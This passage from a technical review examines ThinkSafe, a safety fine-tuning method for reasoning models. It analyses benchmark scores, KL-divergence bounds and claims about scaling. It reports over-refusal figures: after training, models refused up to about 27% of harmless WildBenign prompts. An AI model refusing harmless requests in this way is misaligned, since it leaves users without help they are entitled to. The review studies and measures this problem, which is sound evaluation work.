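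Up to 8B, Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with five other methods. DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and SafePath appeared earlier. SafeChain copies long reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and SafeKey uses STAR-1's examples but adds a training component that strengthens safety signals inside the model. Each method kept its original number of examples and epochs, so STAR-1 got about 625 updates (1,000 examples over five epochs) while ThinkSafe got roughly 15,000. Some of ThinkSafe's lead may come from the extra training. At 14B and 32B, Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with only DirectRefusal and SafeChain.

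### Scores by model size

All figures for the Qwen3 models are percentages, and lower is better for safety and over-refusal:

| Size | Safety average, before | Safety average, after | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 48.22 | 29.65 | 5.20 | 6.40 | 44.95 | 43.97 |
| 1.7B | 35.27 | 17.38 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 64.87 | 64.39 |
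| 4B | 22.58 | 5.05 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 74.47 | 77.18 |
| 8B | 19.57 | 4.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 76.08 | 78.42 |
| 14B | 17.44 | 3.04 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 82.56 | 82.12 |
| 32B | 19.72 | 5.58 | 1.60 | 4.40 | 82.69 | 82.85 |

Training improved safety at every size. Among the trained models, the safety average is about 12 points lower at 1.7B than at 0.6B, another 12 points lower at 4B, and between 3 and 6 from 4B upwards. Over-refusal also rose at every size, by at most 2.8 points, or seven XSTest prompts. Reasoning performance was largely preserved. The small loss at 14B comes mostly from AIME, where the trained model gave four fewer correct answers out of 240.

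The DeepSeek models improved less. Their safety averages, where lower is safer, fell from 50.24 to 42.20 at 1.5B, from 43.73 to 29.46 at 7B and from 39.11 to 19.09 at 8B, while reasoning stayed level or rose. After training, the 8B DeepSeek model was still less safe than Qwen3-1.7B, so size alone doesn't determine how well ThinkSafe works.

The 8B DeepSeek model is also the only case where another method was safer than ThinkSafe. STAR-1 had a safety average of 13.59, against 19.09 for ThinkSafe. Most of the difference came from StrongReject, where the STAR-1 model gave harmful responses 3.51% of the time and the ThinkSafe model 26.52%. But the STAR-1 model refused 12% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for the ThinkSafe model, and had a lower reasoning average, 64.51 against 67.57.

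### What the claim of realisation requires

These scores show that training reached the optimum only if they are good, good scores imply that the trained model is close to its target, and that target is p_ref+.

The scores are good from 4B upwards. At 0.6B, the trained model still gave harmful responses to 37% of prompts, averaged over the three tests, so the scores there are not evidence of a close fit to a safe target. Using Llama-Guard-3 as both filter and judge is a weakness, because a harmful response that it misclassifies as safe can enter the training data and then count as safe in the test. The effect is probably modest, since ThinkSafe's scores barely changed when WildGuard filtered the data instead.

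The inference from good scores to closeness to the target distribution is much weaker, because Lee and colleagues report no estimate of δ, although their scores imply a minimum value for it.

### Lower bounds on the fitting error

For any prompt, δ is at least −log α_θ, where α_θ is the trained model's acceptance rate. Because −log is convex, the average of −log α_θ over prompts is at least −log of the average acceptance rate. The average δ on HarmBench is therefore at least −log(1 − h), where h is the harmful-response rate. For Qwen3-32B, h is 0.1047, so the average δ is at least −log(1 − 0.1047) = 0.11 nats.

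| Size | HarmBench harmful rate, before | HarmBench harmful rate, after | Lower bound before, nats | Lower bound after, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.44% | 40.37% | 1.15 | 0.52 |
| 1.7B | 52.66% | 28.74% | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 4B | 38.21% | 9.63% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 8B | 35.05% | 9.14% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 14B | 29.90% | 6.31% | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 32B | 35.71% | 10.47% | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The "before" column shows the same formula applied to the untrained model. At 0.6B, the error after training is still at least half a nat, so it is hard to say that the model reaches the target on these prompts. From 4B upwards, the scores are consistent with a small error.

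The results are also consistent with a large divergence from the safe target. One response per prompt is enough to estimate the average acceptance rate but doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. If the 32B model fails equally often on every prompt, the acceptance term is 0.11 nats. If it complies 99.9% of the time on about a tenth of the prompts and never on the others, the harmful-response rate is the same but the acceptance term averages 0.72 nats. Neither figure includes the mismatch among accepted responses, which a harmful-response rate cannot measure.

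Sampling error is smaller but not negligible. With 602 prompts, the 95% range is about 0.08 to 0.14 nats at 32B and 0.04 to 0.09 at 14B. The bounds apply to the distribution that produced the test responses. If Lee and colleagues sampled these responses at temperature 0.6, as they did for the reasoning tests, the minimum for the model's unmodified probabilities could be different.

Safety scores don't give an upper bound on the distance from p_ref+. Models A and B, described earlier, had equal safety scores but very different distances, and the published results contain likely cases of the same problem. On StrongReject, Qwen3-0.6B's lower bound is 0.13 nats after DirectRefusal training and 0.41 after ThinkSafe, even though DirectRefusal's single fixed piece of reasoning is very unlikely to match the varied responses in p_ref+. The STAR-1 exception raises the same problem. On HarmBench, the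 8B DeepSeek model's lower bound is 0.24 nats after STAR-1 and 0.32 after ThinkSafe. If a better safety score meant a smaller distance from p_ref+, the external data would have brought the model closer to its native target than its self-generated data did. That is possible, but the safety scores alone are not enough to infer it.

The token-by-token comparison by Fu and colleagues doesn't estimate δ either, because it used text generated by the untrained model and averaged the two directions of KL. It also covered only Qwen3-0.6B, so it can't show whether larger models come closer to their targets.

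### Harmless prompts

Harmless prompts are the fairest test of the claim because their examples did come from p_ref+, apart from the changes that temperature and truncation introduced.

The native target can change any average score by at most 1 − α, so it should leave reasoning scores almost unchanged. After ThinkSafe training, however, Qwen3-8B's GPQA score rose from 50.69% to 59.67%. The filter had discarded only 0.74% of that model's harmless training responses. If the acceptance rate on science questions is similar, the target could account for less than one point of the nine-point gain. Allowing one point for the filter and solving the earlier limit on score changes for δ gives an average δ of at least 2 × (0.090 − 0.010)² = 0.013 nats.

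The gain may have little to do with ThinkSafe, since all five other methods raised the same score by 7 to 11 points. A change in the length or format of the answers could explain that. Although users would presumably welcome the gain, it is still a departure from the reference model, so it can't be evidence that the trained model matches a target whose expected score is nearly the same as the reference model's.

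Fu and colleagues' reproduction of ThinkSafe, which updated all the model's parameters, offers a stronger test. Besides XSTest, they measured refusals on WildBenign, the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak:

| Model | XSTest refusals after training | WildBenign refusals before | WildBenign refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.07% | 0.20% | 24.44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.60% | 0.00% | 7.62% |
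| Qwen3-8B | 1.33% | 0.50% | 14.92% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.80% | 0.50% | 26.98% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 1.33% | 0.50% | 14.60% |

The trained models look much less prone to over-refusal on XSTest than on WildBenign. The difference matters for the realisation claim because the native target, p_ref+, contains hardly any refusals of WildBenign prompts. Untrained Qwen3-8B refused 0.5% of these prompts, and conditioning on the filter can raise this rate by at most 1 − α. If 1 − α is one percentage point, the native target refuses at most 1.5%, while the trained model refused 14.92%.

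Sorting responses into refusals and everything else can't increase the KL divergence, and neither can averaging over prompts first. The average δ is therefore at least

0.015 log(0.015 / 0.149) + 0.985 log(0.985 / 0.851) = 0.11 nats

The same calculation gives at least 0.23 nats for Qwen3-0.6B and at least 0.05 for Qwen3-1.7B. The 8B model has a larger minimum error than the 1.7B model on prompts where p_ref+ was the intended target. These bounds apply to the reproduction, and adapters may stay closer to the reference model. Running the original ThinkSafe models on WildBenign would test this.

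### The target on harmful prompts

On harmful prompts, ThinkSafe trains towards the steered target instead of p_ref+. Lee and colleagues don't report V, which limits how far apart the two distributions can be, or the native acceptance rates on their training prompts. They also don't report the share of steered responses that the filter discarded for the 14B and 32B models.

In the earlier four-response example, a model that matched the steered target perfectly would pass the filter every time and have a HarmBench bound of zero, but it would still be 0.311 nats from the native target. Good safety scores therefore can't show which of the two targets a model has approached, even if its fit is perfect.

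The native target is easiest to try directly on the largest models. Llama-Guard-3 accepted 70% of the responses Qwen3-14B gave on HarmBench before training, and 65% on WildJailbreak. For Qwen3-32B, both figures were about 64%. Ordinary rejection sampling would therefore need only a few draws on most prompts, although some prompts surely have much lower acceptance rates. A developer could train one copy of the 14B model on native examples and another on steered ones, then estimate each copy's distance from p_ref+ on fresh responses. This would test the claim far more directly than more safety scores would.

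Lee and colleagues may use "realizable" to mean only that their procedure still produces safe, capable models at 14B and 32B. The results support this weaker claim well.

### Does the advantage grow with size?

Lee and colleagues also say that the advantages of self-generation over external supervision grow as models get larger. SafeChain is the only method with an external teacher that they ran at all six sizes. The table below compares it with ThinkSafe, with a negative number where training made the safety average worse:

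| Size | Untrained safety average ÷ ThinkSafe's | Points gained by ThinkSafe | Points gained by SafeChain | ThinkSafe's safety lead | ThinkSafe's reasoning lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.6 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 15.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7B | 2.0 | 17.9 | −2.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| 4B | 4.5 | 17.5 | −9.1 | 26.6 | 3.3 |
| 8B | 4.3 | 15.1 | −9.9 | 24.9 | −0.3 |
| 14B | 5.7 | 14.4 | −15.7 | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| 32B | 3.5 | 14.1 | −12.0 | 26.1 | 3.0 |

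The safety lead is larger at 14B and 32B than at 0.6B, but ThinkSafe's own gain in points gets steadily smaller. The lead grows because SafeChain makes the larger models less safe. On StrongReject, it raised Qwen3-14B's harmful-response rate from 3.19% to 46.65%. A method can beat such a baseline by a wide margin without having become any better itself. (Larger models start out safer, so ThinkSafe also has fewer points left to gain.)

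The reasoning lead over SafeChain was largest at 0.6B parameters, vanished at 8B and returned to about three points at 14B and 32B, so it did not grow with model size.

A more demanding comparison is with the best external-teacher method at each size, which was STAR-1 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B, and SafeKey at 4B. ThinkSafe's safety lead over that method was 12.3 points at 0.6B, 8.2 at 1.7B, 12.3 at 4B and 10.9 at 8B. Neither STAR-1 nor SafeKey was tested on the two largest models, so the results can't show whether the lead grows beyond 8B.

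The ratio in the second column peaks at 14B and falls at 32B. Much of the fall comes from WildJailbreak, where the 14B model gave 69 harmful responses out of 2,000 and the 32B model gave 143. Randomness in sampling one response per prompt is unlikely to explain a doubling, but variation between training runs might. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three of their own Qwen3-8B recipes with a second random seed, the average harmful-response rate differed by up to 2.3 points and XSTest refusals by up to 8. The 14B and 32B models differ by 2.7 points in average harmful-response rate and 2 points on XSTest. Only one result is published per size, so the drop at 32B may be a real reversal or an unlucky run. Training with several seeds at both sizes would help to settle this.

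### Independent evidence on scale

López-Ávila and colleagues measured average harmful-response rates for untrained models that were close to those in the ThinkSafe results, with 26.26% against 25.96% for Qwen3-8B and 58.31% against 57.90% for DeepSeek's 7B model. The tests therefore seem reproducible. However, they trained on political prompts, so the results from their trained models can't be used to check the ThinkSafe scores.

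Fu and colleagues reproduced ThinkSafe on three sizes of Qwen3 and found a mixed trend. ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by 7.4 points at 0.6B, 3.6 at 1.7B and 0.7 at 8B, which supports the idea that larger models tolerate the training better. It also trailed their own method, OPSA, in composite safety by less as size increased, from 5.5 points to 3.1 and then 0.3, although both methods were close to the maximum score at 8B.

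Against the external teacher, ThinkSafe's composite safety lead grew from 11.7 points at 0.6B to 14.7 and then 16.8 at 8B. SafeChain again left the 8B model less safe than it was before training. ThinkSafe's reasoning lead shrank from 5.3 points to 1.5, then became a deficit of 0.9 at 8B. On the two DeepSeek models, both leads were larger at 8B than at 1.5B. So an outside group also found that ThinkSafe's safety lead grows with model size, but whether its reasoning lead grows or shrinks depends on the model family.

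Small models had lower HarmBench rates after ThinkSafe in the reproduction, which trained all parameters, than in the original experiments with adapters. Qwen3-0.6B's rate was 7.58% rather than 40.37%, and Qwen3-1.7B's was 8.75% rather than 28.74%. Some of the apparent benefit of scale may therefore come from small models needing more than rank-32 adapters to learn the task. The comparison is rough, because the untrained 0.6B model scored 83.20% in one set-up and 68.44% in the other. Fu and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens and chose the training epoch with the best composite score on the safety tests themselves, which makes the result look better than it should.

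Xie and colleagues also tried their rewriting method on a 32B model. Rewriting DirectRefusal's examples raised the model's average reasoning score from 47.0% to 60.1%, a smaller gain than at 7B. Three of the four reasoning tests were the same at both sizes. On those three, the advantage of rewritten data fell from 37.3 points at 7B to 17.5 at 32B, because the original data harmed the larger model less.

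On those three tests, the 32B model scored 8.8 points lower after safety training on rewritten data than before it, almost as large a drop as the 9.2 points at 7B. Its safe-response rate on WildJailbreak was lower with the rewritten data (82.0%) than with the original (91.6%). Rewriting keeps the external source's choice of response, so we can't directly predict ThinkSafe's results from these. But they are evidence against a general rule that training data in a model's own words matters more as models grow.

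ThinkSafe's limitations section still gives the range of model sizes as 0.6B to 8B, apparently because Lee and colleagues did not update it when they added the two larger models. It also lists behaviour at 70B and above as still to be validated. Xie and colleagues also stopped at 32B and call for tests at 70B and beyond.
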